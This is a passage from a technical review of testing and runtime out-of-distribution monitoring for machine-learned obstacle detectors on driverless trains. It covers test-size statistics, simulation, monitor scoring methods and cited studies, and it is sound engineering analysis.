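Bayesian inference uses what the developer knew before the test, which the zero-failure test ignores. It starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible miss rate, and updates it with the test results. But nobody can justify a complete prior for a new detector, and an optimistic one can make a short test look convincing.

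In conservative Bayesian inference, the developer states only what the earlier evidence supports, for instance "we are 90% confident that the detector misses at most one person in 1,000". Many priors fit this statement, and the method updates all of them and takes the most pessimistic result. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) lists this method among the most common ways to estimate the failure rates of driverless cars.

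For a test without misses, one can find the worst case by hand. Let $\theta$ be the prior confidence that the miss rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and let $p$ be the larger rate that the developer wants to rule out. The most pessimistic prior puts all of $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and everything else just above $p$, where a bad detector has the best chance of passing. After $n$ encounters without a miss, the confidence that the detector meets $p$ is at least

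$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

The table gives the number of encounters needed for 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%, when $\varepsilon$ is one in 1,000.

| Prior confidence that the detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 | Encounters without a miss |
|---|---|
| 20% | 479 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |

With strong prior evidence, the developer can stop after 83 encounters instead of the 299 needed for the plain test. With weak prior evidence, the method needs more encounters than the plain test, but its 95% is the probability that the detector meets the target, which the plain test does not provide.

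The main difficulty is justifying the prior. For a detector with a long record in similar trains, 90% might be reasonable. For a first learned detector, the evidence would be measures such as careful labelling and robustness tests, and nobody has shown how these translate into a miss rate. An assessor could reasonably allow only 20%, in which case the method saves nothing.

The prior also has to concern a miss rate well below the target. If the target is 1% and the developer can say only that the miss rate is at most 1% with 90% confidence, the most pessimistic prior gives a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 1% and a 10% chance that it is barely higher. No test can distinguish these two rates, so the guaranteed confidence that the detector meets the target stays at 90% even after a million encounters.

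A single miss is even more damaging, because it reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero. The statement about one in 1,000 also allows a prior in which the good detector is perfect, and one miss rules out a perfect detector. To avoid this, the developer has to argue before testing that the miss rate cannot be below some floor. That is easy to believe, but the developer then has to defend the value chosen for the floor.

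### Error estimates for neural networks

Testers can also use the network's internal structure to plan the test. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) compared this approach with a plain statistical test in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They worked on an aviation project led by Airbus but used driverless freight trains as their example because they lacked aircraft data.

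In their plain test, the network sorts single images into "obstacle" and "no obstacle". They assume that it misses about 4% of obstacles, which they consider tolerable because their freight-train design has several detection channels. They want to know this rate to within 0.1 percentage points on the unsafe side, with 99.9% confidence. The margin of error is

$$e = \frac{1}{2n} + z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

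where $\hat{p}$ is the measured miss rate and $z$ is 3.09 for this confidence. The result is 367,702 images. It is so much larger than 299 mainly because of the narrow margin. A margin of one percentage point would need only about 3,800.

Two of the researchers had earlier rejected plain sampling in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023), arguing that very small error rates would require an impractically large number of test images. The later report regards several hundred thousand images as manageable, since in its view current training methods cannot guarantee error rates below 1% anyway. Its main objection is now that the tests may not be independent. A tester may choose a pedestrian, a car and a fallen tree as three different obstacles, but the network may process them in much the same way, so that they do not count as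 three separate tests.

Peleska and colleagues therefore divide the possible images into equivalence classes. Two images are in the same class if one can change gradually into the other without changing the network's answer along the way. The test then has three steps:

1. Use the training and validation images to find the classes, including those in which the network overlooks an obstacle.
2. Draw random test images in batches, each large enough to hit every known class at least once.
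3. Add up the estimated probabilities of the dangerous classes, plus an allowance for classes that nobody has found yet. To be safe, assume that the network misses every obstacle in those.

One worked example has ten types of obstacle, of which at most two appear together. That gives 55 combinations, and with three dangerous classes for each, there are 165 ways to miss an obstacle. If the overall miss rate is 2%, each of these occurs in about one image in 8,000. A batch needs roughly 53,000 images on average to include every class, and 90,000 were enough in all the simulated draws. Five batches of 90,000 make 450,000 images, which give an upper limit of about 2.1% on the miss rate. If no new class turns up in them, the zero-failure formula gives a total probability of unknown classes below about 1.5 in 100,000, again with 99.9% confidence.

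These numbers describe the size of a test and do not measure how well a detector works. The class counts are fictitious, and the 2.1% is little more than the assumed 2% plus a margin. The team had so far tried its method for finding classes only on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. It expected the method to work on colour images of real obstacles. The number of test images needed depends on the number of classes, and whether a large detector would have a few hundred or many millions is an open question.

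The method also solves only part of the independence problem. It ensures that the test covers every known way the network goes wrong, but the probabilities still come from random draws, which can only be as representative as the collection of images. If the collection has no image of a person under a blanket, even 450,000 draws will not include one.

Following the American standard ANSI/UL 4600, the report also counts a correct answer as an error if the network reached it for the wrong reason. For example, a network that recognises a hat only because there is a face beneath it may overlook a hat on a table. This rule makes sense for a detector that might rely on a person's surroundings, but it makes the error count depend on explanation methods, which are hard to interpret.

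### Averages that hide a blind spot

A detector can pass even a perfectly executed test of the overall miss rate and still never find a certain kind of person. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, object to purely statistical measures of machine learning because these may not reveal rare situations in which the function consistently does badly.

The following results are made up. The last column gives the highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence.

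| Person on the track | Encounters | Missed | Miss rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, daylight | 2,100 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Upright, dark | 800 | 3 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Sitting or crouching | 87 | 0 | 0% | 3.4% |
| Lying between the rails | 13 | 13 | 100% | 100% |
| All | 3,000 | 18 | 0.6% | 0.9% |

The detector passes a 1% target with 95% confidence, yet it misses everyone who is lying down, and they are the least likely to get out of the way. If nine in ten of the other people it misses step aside and nobody lying down does, the 18 misses lead to about 13.5 collisions, 13 of them with people lying between the rails. The detector misses nobody who is sitting or crouching (third row), but 87 encounters are too few to show that it meets the target for them.

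The average miss rate also depends on where the test took place. On a line where people lie on the track ten times as often, the same detector would miss about 4.5% of people. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* criticises much of the work on road vehicles for estimating failure rates in particular scenarios without modelling how often each scenario occurs across the whole operational design domain. A developer needs both the miss rate in each condition and the share of encounters that happen in that condition.

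The overall rate still determines how many people die, and a railway can't require 299 encounters for every conceivable condition. But the table shows a defect that can't be seen in the average, and the developer could perhaps fix it with more training images of people lying down.

A table can only contain conditions that somebody thought of. Hunter and colleagues offer a method called SACRED for finding the important ones before a system exists. They developed it with support from Siemens Mobility, with a proposed driverless light-rail system in Berlin in mind. It has seven steps:

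1. Turn the idea for the system into a description of where and how it will run.
2. Look for hazards in that description and in the history of earlier systems, and classify them as physical or digital.
3. Check the hazards with people who do the job today, for example by interviewing drivers, and read past incident reports.
4. Rank the hazards by importance. If step 3 revealed new ones, update the description and repeat steps 2 and 3.
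5. Decide how the system should respond to the important hazards, and what happens if it misses one.
6. Compare the planned design with technology that is available now.
7. Write down the limits within which the system can run safely.

The third step is the most valuable for the table above, because a driver who has seen someone asleep on the track would tell the developer to add that row. However, this introductory paper leaves the details of the steps to later work and reports no results, so it gives no evidence that SACRED finds more blind spots than an ordinary hazard analysis.

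### Simulation and the gap to real images

Nobody can test a train on real people lying between the rails, so much of the evidence for such rows has to come from dummies or simulation. Ashmore and colleagues describe adding artificial samples as the usual remedy when real data would be too expensive or dangerous to collect. Railways have little choice at present, because as of December 2023 Peleska and colleagues knew of no public collection of real obstacles on railway tracks. They planned to add artificial obstacles to Open Sensor Data for Rail 2023, a new set of recordings from the research centre DZSF and the infrastructure company DB Netz.

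Simulation is good at producing rare events. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) starts from an assumed distribution of traffic conditions and a continuous measure of safety, and estimates how often that measure falls below a threshold. For a train, the measure could be the distance left between the stopped train and the person. A near miss at two metres then helps the software find worse cases, which a record of only "hit" or "not hit" would not. The software can also simulate dangerous cases more often than they occur and correct for this by giving each a lower weight. If one person in 230 is lying down, as in the table, a developer could make it one in two in the simulation.

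The correction depends on the assumed distribution. If a simulation assumes that one person in 10,000 lies on the track when the true figure is one in 230, it will understate that part of the risk by a factor of more than 40, however many runs it includes. Sarkar and Czarnecki try to reduce this problem for cars by modelling how people with limited information make decisions in traffic. The aim is to estimate how likely rare behaviour is without needing many recordings of it. A similar approach might work for people at level crossings, though probably less well for someone who is drunk or unconscious.

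A detector may find simulated people more easily than real ones, so testing it on synthetic images can understate its miss rate. The real miss rate can't exceed the simulated miss rate plus the share of encounters in which the detector finds the simulated person but misses the real one. To measure that share, the developer can film real encounters and reproduce each in the simulator. Showing that this share is below 1% takes 299 matched pairs without such a disagreement. But 299 real encounters without a miss would support a miss rate below 1% without any simulation.

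Simulation therefore doesn't reduce the number of real tests needed to support an overall claim, unless the developer can argue that the gap between simulation and reality is similar in conditions with no real tests. That argument is plausible for small changes, such as a person wearing a different jacket, but much less plausible for rain, where the simulator has to reproduce drops on the lens, reflections and poor contrast at once.

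Using the same simulator for training and testing can also hide errors. A network could learn to recognise people by a quirk of the simulated images, such as edges that are slightly too sharp. It would then do well on new simulated people but worse on real ones.

### Staged tests and shadow mode

In a staged test, a real train approaches a dummy or another object on a closed track. The team knows what is there, so it notices every missed detection. At one encounter every ten minutes, it can complete 299 in about 50 hours. Staged tests also include the real lens, vibration and brakes. Their main weakness is limited variety. A test centre has the same few curves and backgrounds every day, and a dummy doesn't stumble or turn round at the sound of the horn, as a person might.

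In shadow mode, the system runs in ordinary service with a driver in charge, so the people, weather and background are real, but encounters are infrequent. At one encounter per 1,000 hours, a single train would take 60 years to collect 299, while a fleet of 100 would take about seven months. The same fleet would need 60 years to collect enough encounters to support a miss rate of one in 10,000.

These times depend heavily on the encounter rate. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that an obstacle or a degraded image occurs every 12 hours, and at that rate one train could collect 299 cases in less than a year. Because this rate includes degraded images, it is little help in estimating how soon the railway would have enough encounters with people.

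Shadow mode is much better at measuring needless braking. Every hour on an empty track counts as a test, and a reviewer can check each alarm against the recording. Running a detector for 3,000 hours without a false alarm supports a false-alarm rate below one per 1,000 hours, and one train can log those hours in about seven months.

To find people the detector missed, the railway needs a second source of evidence, as in the safety case for the invented train. The driver's reports help, but drivers also overlook people, most likely in the dark or rain, when the detector struggles too. If both miss the same person, nothing marks the recording as different from one of empty track. Reviewers or a second type of sensor could search a sample of these unmarked recordings, but people are so rare that a random sample would contain almost none. It makes more sense to search recordings from places where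 people are likely to be, such as station approaches and known shortcuts, and then adjust the result for the rest of the line.

The driver's actions also change the encounters on which the detector is tested. Suppose a driver sees someone 400 metres ahead and brakes, and the detector finds the person at 150 metres, when the train is already slow. The detector succeeded in the recording, but without the driver the train would have reached that point much sooner and at full speed. The detector would have had fewer images to work from, and the train would have had too little distance to stop. The railway should therefore count a success in shadow mode only if the detector found the person early enough for the train to stop from the speed it would have been travelling without a driver.

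## Inputs the model was not prepared for, and how to detect them

A train that runs for thirty years will encounter things that nobody staged on a test track. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor runs alongside the detector, scores how unfamiliar each input is, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Engineers have to decide what the monitor should detect before they build it, because "out of distribution" has several meanings.

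### Unfamiliar, wrong and dangerous

An input may lie outside the operational design domain (ODD), differ from the training data, cause the model to err, or involve danger to someone. These properties often occur together, but none of them implies the others.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, describes nested regions. The largest, W, contains everything that could happen in the world. C is the ODD, and M is the part of the ODD that the model covers. M has gaps, B, where training went badly. The review gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside C. A rare European sign with very few training images is inside C but outside M. A sign that the model failed to learn because of poorly chosen training settings is in B.

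Hodge and colleagues call both the rare sign and the badly learned sign OOD with respect to the model. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use the term only for inputs unlike the training data, so they treat the badly learned sign as an in-distribution error. This narrower usage is more practical, because collecting more images would probably help with the rare sign but not with the badly learned one, which already has plenty.

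Neither scheme has a region for danger. The table adds one, for a hypothetical train that needs 100 metres to stop and whose ODD excludes dense fog.

| In the ODD? | Like the training data? | Model right? | Example | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A track worker in an orange vest, found at 150 m | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | A man in a dark coat, like thousands in the training images, missed | Yes |
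| Yes | No | Yes | A sofa across the rails, reported as an obstacle though no training image shows one | No |
| Yes | No | No | A person under a grey blanket, missed | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | A person in dense fog, which some training images show, found at 60 m | Yes, the train cannot stop |
| No | Yes | No | An empty track in the same fog, reported as blocked | Little, a needless stop |
| No | No | Yes | An empty track on a line with an unfamiliar third rail, reported as clear | No |
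| No | No | No | A person on that line, missed | Yes |

A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor would raise an alarm for the sofa, which the detector handled correctly, but not for the man in the dark coat. The person in fog is in danger even though the detector found them.

Training sets often include data from outside the ODD, like the fog images. Dario and colleagues compared a public collection of runway images with the ODD for an aircraft landing system and found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images were inside it. They removed the rest before training.

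A monitor for the ODD can often be conventional software, since a train can measure many operating conditions, such as its position, its speed and the visibility, without interpreting a camera image. Engineers can verify a rule like "slow down if visibility is below 200 metres" in the usual way. However, the definition in DIN DKE SPEC 99004 also covers all the relevant surroundings, and no sensor measures all of those. Dario and colleagues' ODD for runways required clear daylight and an unobstructed view, but the data included no weather, so their monitor checked only the aircraft's position and attitude.

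### Three kinds of shift

OOD describes a single input, while a shift is a change in the whole stream of inputs. Hodge and colleagues define three kinds, where $x$ is the input, $y$ the correct label and $p$ a probability:

- *Covariate shift.* $p(x)$ changes but $p(y|x)$ stays the same. In November the images become darker and wetter, but a person in them is still a person. A blurred lens or a move to another country can have the same effect.
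- *Label shift.* $p(y)$ changes but $p(x|y)$ stays the same. After a school opens beside the line, people appear more often, though each of them looks like people did before. Hodge and colleagues also use the term when a new class appears, which on a railway might be delivery robots.
- *Concept shift.* $p(y|x)$ changes but $p(x)$ stays the same. The railway decides that workers standing in a marked refuge beside the track no longer count as obstacles, so the same picture now needs a different answer.

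A monitor that scores one image at a time can detect many covariate shifts, but not the extra schoolchildren, because each image looks ordinary and only a count over days or weeks would reveal the change. Concept shift, by definition, does not show in the images. The safe.trAIn project dismissed it on the grounds that people will not change during a train's lifetime, but the rules about people may change. Detecting slow changes like these mostly requires comparing records across the fleet.

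### How a monitor scores an input

Most monitors reduce the input to a number and compare it with a threshold.

*Softmax confidence* uses the detector's own output. For each class $k$, the network produces a number $z_k$, known as a logit, and the softmax formula turns the logits into values that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The monitor takes the largest of the classes' softmax probabilities as the model's confidence and raises an alarm if it is too low. Suppose the logits for "person", "vehicle" and "empty track" are 6, 2 and 1. The confidence in "person" is then 97.6%. An unfamiliar object might give much weaker evidence for all three classes, with logits of 3, −1 and −2. The confidence is still 97.6%, because softmax depends only on the differences between the logits.

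The *energy score* keeps the overall level:

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

A higher energy means a less familiar input. The energy is −6.0 for the first input and −3.0 for the odd object, so a threshold of −4.5 separates them.

*Distance in feature space* uses an earlier stage of the network, where a list of numbers $h$ (the features) describes the image. Engineers calculate the average features $\mu_c$ of the training images in each class $c$, and a matrix $\Sigma$ that records how much the features usually vary. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

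$$d(x) = \min_c \sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)}$$

This measures distance in units of the usual variation. If one feature typically varies by 1 and another by 10, a deviation of 3 in the first is more suspicious than a deviation of 10 in the second. Simpler versions measure the distance to the nearest training example, or check whether the features lie inside a box that encloses the training examples.

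*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a robot monitor that applies this idea to predicted future states. The monitor simulates 200 possible continuations 10 steps ahead and measures how far they are from situations in human demonstrations. If the average distance is above 0.06, it classifies the state as unfamiliar. Otherwise, a separate check predicts whether the robot is about to fail at a familiar task. The approach is attractive for trains, which need warning well in advance, but predicting a robot's own movements is probably easier than predicting what will appear round a bend.

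*Reconstruction error* requires a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. The score is the average squared difference between the $n$ original pixels $x_i$ and the rebuilt ones $\hat{x}_i$:

$$r(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$$

An autoencoder trained on familiar images should reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly, and SMIRK uses this to detect unfamiliar images. But the reconstruction error averaged over the whole image is a poor guide to small obstacles. With the 30-degree camera from the braking example, a person 300 metres away covers roughly 6 by 22 pixels, or one pixel in 15,000 of a two-million-pixel image. A few raindrops on the lens could easily affect the average more than the person does.

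An *ensemble* consists of several networks trained separately on the same task, and the score is how much their outputs differ. If five networks put the probability of a person at 90, 88, 92, 89 and 91%, the standard deviation is about 1.4 percentage points. If they give 90, 20, 70, 40 and 30%, it is about 26 points. Five networks need about five times as much computing as one, and if none was trained on images of a person under a blanket, all five may give a similarly low probability that a person is on the track. Hodge and colleagues consider common forms of this method inadequate for most safety-critical use in operation, though suitable for verification and for systems with a low safety integrity level.

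*Vision-language embeddings* come from models such as CLIP, which was trained on captioned images. CLIP turns images and phrases into lists of numbers, which a monitor can compare to measure how well an image matches a phrase. Engineers can describe the expected scene as "a clear railway track" and treat images that match it poorly as unfamiliar. Hodge and colleagues report an application to cars that groups familiar driving scenes and flags images outside every group. Describing a scene in words is convenient, but CLIP was trained on far more kinds of images than a railway detector, so a scene can resemble CLIP's training images and still be completely new to the detector.

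In a comparison by Averly and Chao that Hodge and colleagues cite, no detection score was best on every data set and model, though plain softmax confidence did best overall. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) cites a proof that OOD detection is not learnable in some settings, which means roughly that no learning method can guarantee a nearly optimal monitor there, however many familiar examples it receives. The proof doesn't rule out a useful monitor for one railway line, but it means even a good general method needs to be tested on that line.

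### Built-in and separate monitors

Hodge and colleagues divide monitors into "filters", which are part of the model, and "wrappers", which are separate algorithms around it. A filter such as the energy score needs little extra computing, but its performance depends on the detector's. A wrapper such as an autoencoder needs more computing but provides a separate check that engineers can tailor to the task.

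The distinction between filters and wrappers is blurry. Hodge and colleagues list softmax confidence under both, presumably because a separate program can read a confidence value that the model produces anyway. For a safety case, the category matters less than what information the monitor uses, because a separate program that reads the detector's features will receive bad features whenever the detector does.

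In object detection, many of these scores also apply only to the boxes that the detector draws, so they cannot reveal a person it has missed. Engineers can instead score the whole image or train a monitor to find missed objects, such as the one for traffic signs that Dario and colleagues mention. An obstacle detector needs something similar, since its most dangerous error is to report nothing when an obstacle is present.

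### 1,800 false alarms an hour

Hodge and colleagues recommend writing measurable requirements for a monitor, such as a limit on its false-alarm rate when it catches a given share of unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar images and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones. A camera that takes 10 images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so if nearly all of them are familiar, the monitor will raise about 1,800 false alarms an hour.

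If one image in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar, there are 3.6 such images an hour and the monitor catches about 3.4. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{3.4}{3.4 + 1{,}800} \approx 0.2\%$$

For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%.

Combining images seems to solve this. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm only if at least eight of the last ten images look unfamiliar. If the errors in successive images were independent, the monitor would raise less than one false alarm in 10,000 hours and still catch 98.8% of unfamiliar objects that stay in view for a second.

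But successive images aren't independent. Suppose all 1,800 false alarms an hour come from scenes, such as an unusual bridge, that each stay in view for five seconds, or 50 images. There are then 36 such scenes an hour, and the eight-out-of-ten rule removes none of them. Truly unfamiliar objects also stay in view, and at five seconds each, 3.6 unfamiliar images an hour correspond to one object every 14 hours. The train has about 500 false alarms for each real one, so 0.2% of the alarms are correct, as before.

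Combining images removes only errors that flicker. If nine-tenths of the false alarms were flickers and the rest persisted because the scene did, the rule would leave 3.6 false alarms an hour, or 50 for each unfamiliar object. Developers should therefore record how long false alarms last as well as how many images they affect.

Because trains pass the same bridge every day, engineers can also reduce false alarms there by reviewing the scene once and adding images of it to the data that define what is familiar. Switching off the alarm at that location would be riskier, because the system could then miss a person lying under the bridge.

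### What recent tests found

Researchers often distinguish near cases, which resemble the training data, from far cases, which are obviously different. For a model trained on images of standing people, someone in a wheelchair might be a near case, and an image taken through a muddy lens might be a far case. Far cases are usually easier to recognise, so a benchmark made up of them overstates how well a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs.

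Dario and colleagues tested two monitors on runway images with mild and severe corruption, which roughly correspond to near and far out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Their network, a small version of the YOLOv5 object detector, had to locate a runway. They counted an error when the network missed the runway or drew a box that overlapped poorly with it. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. The error monitor checked whether the network's internal features lay within the range seen in correct detections.

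The table, calculated from their results, shows what share of images each monitor rejected among those the model got wrong and among those it got right. A useful error detector should reject a much larger share of those the model got wrong.

| Corruption | Images the network gets wrong | OOD monitor rejects (wrong / right) | Error monitor rejects (wrong / right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
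| Fog, mild | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Fog, severe | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Out of focus, mild | 25% | 30% / 35% | 22% / 11% |
| Out of focus, severe | 62% | 100% / 100% | 21% / 40% |
| Noise, mild | 32% | 100% / 100% | 12% / 17% |
| Noise, severe | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The OOD monitor detects severe corruption very well, but in every row it rejects images the network gets right at almost the same rate as images it gets wrong. In severe fog, the network was still right 71% of the time, and the monitor rejected nearly all of those correct answers.

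The error monitor does better on clean images and on mild fog and blur, where it rejects images the model gets wrong at about twice the rate of those the model gets right. With noise or severe blur, it rejects images the model gets right at a higher rate than those the model gets wrong, which is worse than rejecting images at random.

Dario and colleagues also combined both monitors with the ODD monitor on the clean images. The combination caught about half of the errors but rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The error rate fell only from 20% across all images to about 18% among those accepted. Dario and colleagues take the share of errors caught as evidence that the three kinds of monitor complement one another, but the result is weak. The OOD monitor was deliberately simple, and a more sophisticated one might do better. They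 conclude that monitors like these reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

Researchers working on road vehicles have gone further towards locating unfamiliar objects. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) reviews methods that mark the unfamiliar pixels instead of scoring the whole image, and analyses their performance on two widely used benchmarks, SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacle track and LostAndFound-NoKnown. Marking pixels avoids the problem of a distant person having too little effect on a score averaged over the whole image. Results on road images may not carry over to trains, which need to detect objects much further ahead.

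### A bicycle on the rail

*RailVQA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries a vision-language model as a fallback for unusual obstacles. A small, fast detector lists the objects it finds in each image. A larger model takes the list and selected images as input and answers questions about the scene in words.

In one example, a bicycle lies across the left rail. The detector, which was trained to find railway objects, people and vehicles, reported "No objects" in all 20 images. This triggered an instruction for the large model to ignore the detector's list and search the images itself. The model found the bicycle and identified the collision risk.

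The example is less impressive because the instruction practically named the answer, listing bicycles, rocks and debris among the things the detector often misses. The question also asked what event was taking place on the track, which implies that there was one. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the model wrongly detects obstacles on an empty track when given the same instruction.

The trigger isn't an OOD monitor either. It responds to a run of empty results, and on a railway nearly all results are empty because the track is clear, so the large model would have to check almost everything. The large model is also slow. In the tests on video, the system produced about 10 tokens (words or parts of words) per second with the better of two language models, so an answer of 100 tokens takes about 10 seconds. A train at 40 km/h travels about 107 metres in that time, which is more than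 its stopping distance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the delay may be a problem in practice.

The benchmark contains 20,000 questions about still images and 1,168 about video clips. On the clips, adding the detector and its list raised the model's overall score from 71.0 to 76.6, but its multiple-choice accuracy only from 84.4% to 84.9%. The images come from two existing railway collections and cover a wide range of scenes, so these averages are poor evidence about rare obstacles.

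### Should a monitor look for errors instead?

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that developers should judge monitors by how well they catch the model's errors. They call this task out-of-model-scope detection. A model's scope is the set of inputs on which it is right, so a perfect monitor would reject all and only the inputs outside that set.

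One argument is that nobody can say exactly where inputs become unfamiliar to a model. In one example, brightening a set of small photographs in steps lowers a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2% and finally 37.9%. Someone has to choose the step at which the images count as out-of-distribution (OOD), whereas the network's errors can be counted by checking its outputs against the correct labels.

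They also tested what a perfect OOD detector would achieve, using the known origin of each image instead of a real monitor. They did this for 27 combinations of familiar and unfamiliar image sets and two networks. Even when the unfamiliar images showed completely new kinds of objects, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because the network also makes mistakes on familiar images. It did worse with altered images and deliberate attacks.

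The share of errors that an OOD detector misses could be much larger on a railway, because unfamiliar images are rare there. Suppose a network makes errors on 5% of familiar images and on all unfamiliar ones. If half of the images are unfamiliar, a perfect OOD detector misses about 5% of the errors. If only one in 10,000 is unfamiliar, errors on familiar images outnumber the others by about 500 to 1, and the detector misses 99.8% of all errors.

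However, missing a person throughout an encounter matters more than missing them in a few images. The network may miss an ordinary pedestrian in a few scattered images but miss a person under a blanket in every image. Unfamiliar inputs may therefore still cause a large share of the dangerous errors, which seems the strongest reason to keep looking for such inputs.

A second reason is that an error monitor can depend on the same faulty features as the model. In Dario and colleagues' tests with severe noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the error monitor caught only 6% of those errors. The OOD monitor rejected every image, which is sensible when the network is wrong that often. Guérin and two of his co-authors also worked on the later paper, so this is not really a dispute between rival groups.

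Guérin and colleagues are right about how to judge a monitor, but their argument doesn't imply that a monitor has to work by examining the model. They describe out-of-model-scope detection as a way of evaluating monitors, not a type of monitor, and recommend including unfamiliar images in the evaluation. A monitor that measures only brightness is fine if tests show that it catches errors that matter.

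For monitors that learn what is normal from training data, they also suggest leaving out the training images that the model gets wrong. In their tests with a monitor based on boxes in feature space, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, without noticeably more false alarms.

Choosing a monitor's threshold remains difficult. For the monitors that needed one, Guérin and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best results on the test data. A train operator can't do this, because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar things will appear. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) studies how to select thresholds and uses the same definition of a good monitor, one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones.

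According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA distinguishes between monitoring the input, the output and the "situation representation", meaning the model's internal description of the scene. The paper proposes rejecting a prediction if the internal features on which the model has been shown to rely are absent. This might catch a confident guess based on nothing relevant, but a model can still misjudge where the runway is when those features are present.

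For a train, it seems best to define perception error by its consequences. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* similarly sets a limit on the perception error a robot's controller can tolerate, then uses an OOD detector to predict when the error will exceed that limit, so that a fallback can take over. A train that always plans to stop 20 metres short of a person can tolerate an error of 5 metres in the person's position, but not one of 50 metres.

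### Modelling an empty tunnel

Another approach is to model the normal scene and treat anything that doesn't belong there as a possible obstacle, so the detector doesn't have to recognise the object. AutomatedTrain's comparison with a digital map works this way. *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks* (2023) applies the approach to camera images, using a network to generate an obstacle-free version of the scene and then looking for semantic differences between that version and the original image. Its evaluation includes artificially inserted obstacles.

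Such a system detects objects because they are unfamiliar, so an unfamiliar object is no longer a reason to distrust the detector. It should easily find both the sofa and the person under a blanket, provided that they stand out clearly enough from the track.

A team from Sakhalin in Russia has built a version for driverless metros, TunnelGuard, which uses a laser scanner. *Сахалинские ИТ-специалисты разработали систему зрения для беспилотного метро* (Взгляд, 2026) reports that it came third in a Moscow competition. The engineers modelled the walls, roof and rails of a normal tunnel, the space the train needs, and the physics of the scanner. Machine learning only helps to decide difficult cases. The software runs on an ordinary laptop processor and, according to the Russian magazine Профиль, takes 56 to 70 milliseconds per scan, within the limit of 100.

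The developers say the system detects a real person on the track at 55.5 metres in almost 100% of cases. Профиль gives the count as 58 out of 60 frames. If the frames were independent, two misses in 60 would support a miss rate of at most about 10%, with 95% confidence. But at one frame every 100 milliseconds, 60 frames could be only six seconds of recording, and a single distance for all of them suggests that neither the person nor the scanner moved much. If they show one person on one occasion, they count as a single successful encounter, which by the zero-failure formula supports only the claim that the miss rate is below 95%, at the same confidence.

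The distance is also short. With the earlier braking figures, a train can stop within 55.5 metres only if it is travelling at about 29 km/h or less. Moscow's transport department says the scanner on the city's driverless test train can detect objects up to 200 metres away, according to Москва 24's *Беспилотный поезд в столичном метро сможет определять объекты* (2026). A train could stop within that distance from about 59 km/h, but 200 metres is a maximum range, and the department does not give the share of people detected at that distance.

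TunnelGuard's false alarms are a bigger obstacle to using it. Its developers cut needless emergency stops on sections of a new metro line from 10.3 to 1.8 per kilometre, but a train would still make one about every 560 metres. In a tunnel, where little changes from day to day, engineers could probably remove many of these stops by correcting the model. On an open line, grass grows, snow drifts and birds land on the rails, so it is much harder to define what is normal.

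## Several detection channels and the question of independence

On a line where a train meets a person once in 1,000 hours, the regulation's starting limit allows a detector to miss one person in 10,000. Thomas and Conrad don't expect a single learned component to come close to that rate. They suggest pairing it with conventional software, running dissimilar models side by side, or checking the results against maps, satellite positioning and the distance measured by wheel rotation. Each separate path from a sensor to an answer is called a channel.

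Detection channels help most when they have different weaknesses. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews the weaknesses of the three main sensors. Cameras give the finest detail but depend on the light. Lidar measures shape and distance with its own laser, but fog, rain and dark, absorbent surfaces weaken the signal. Radar works at night and copes well with bad weather, but reflections can produce ghost targets. Comparing sensor data with a map, as AutomatedTrain did, adds a different kind of check.

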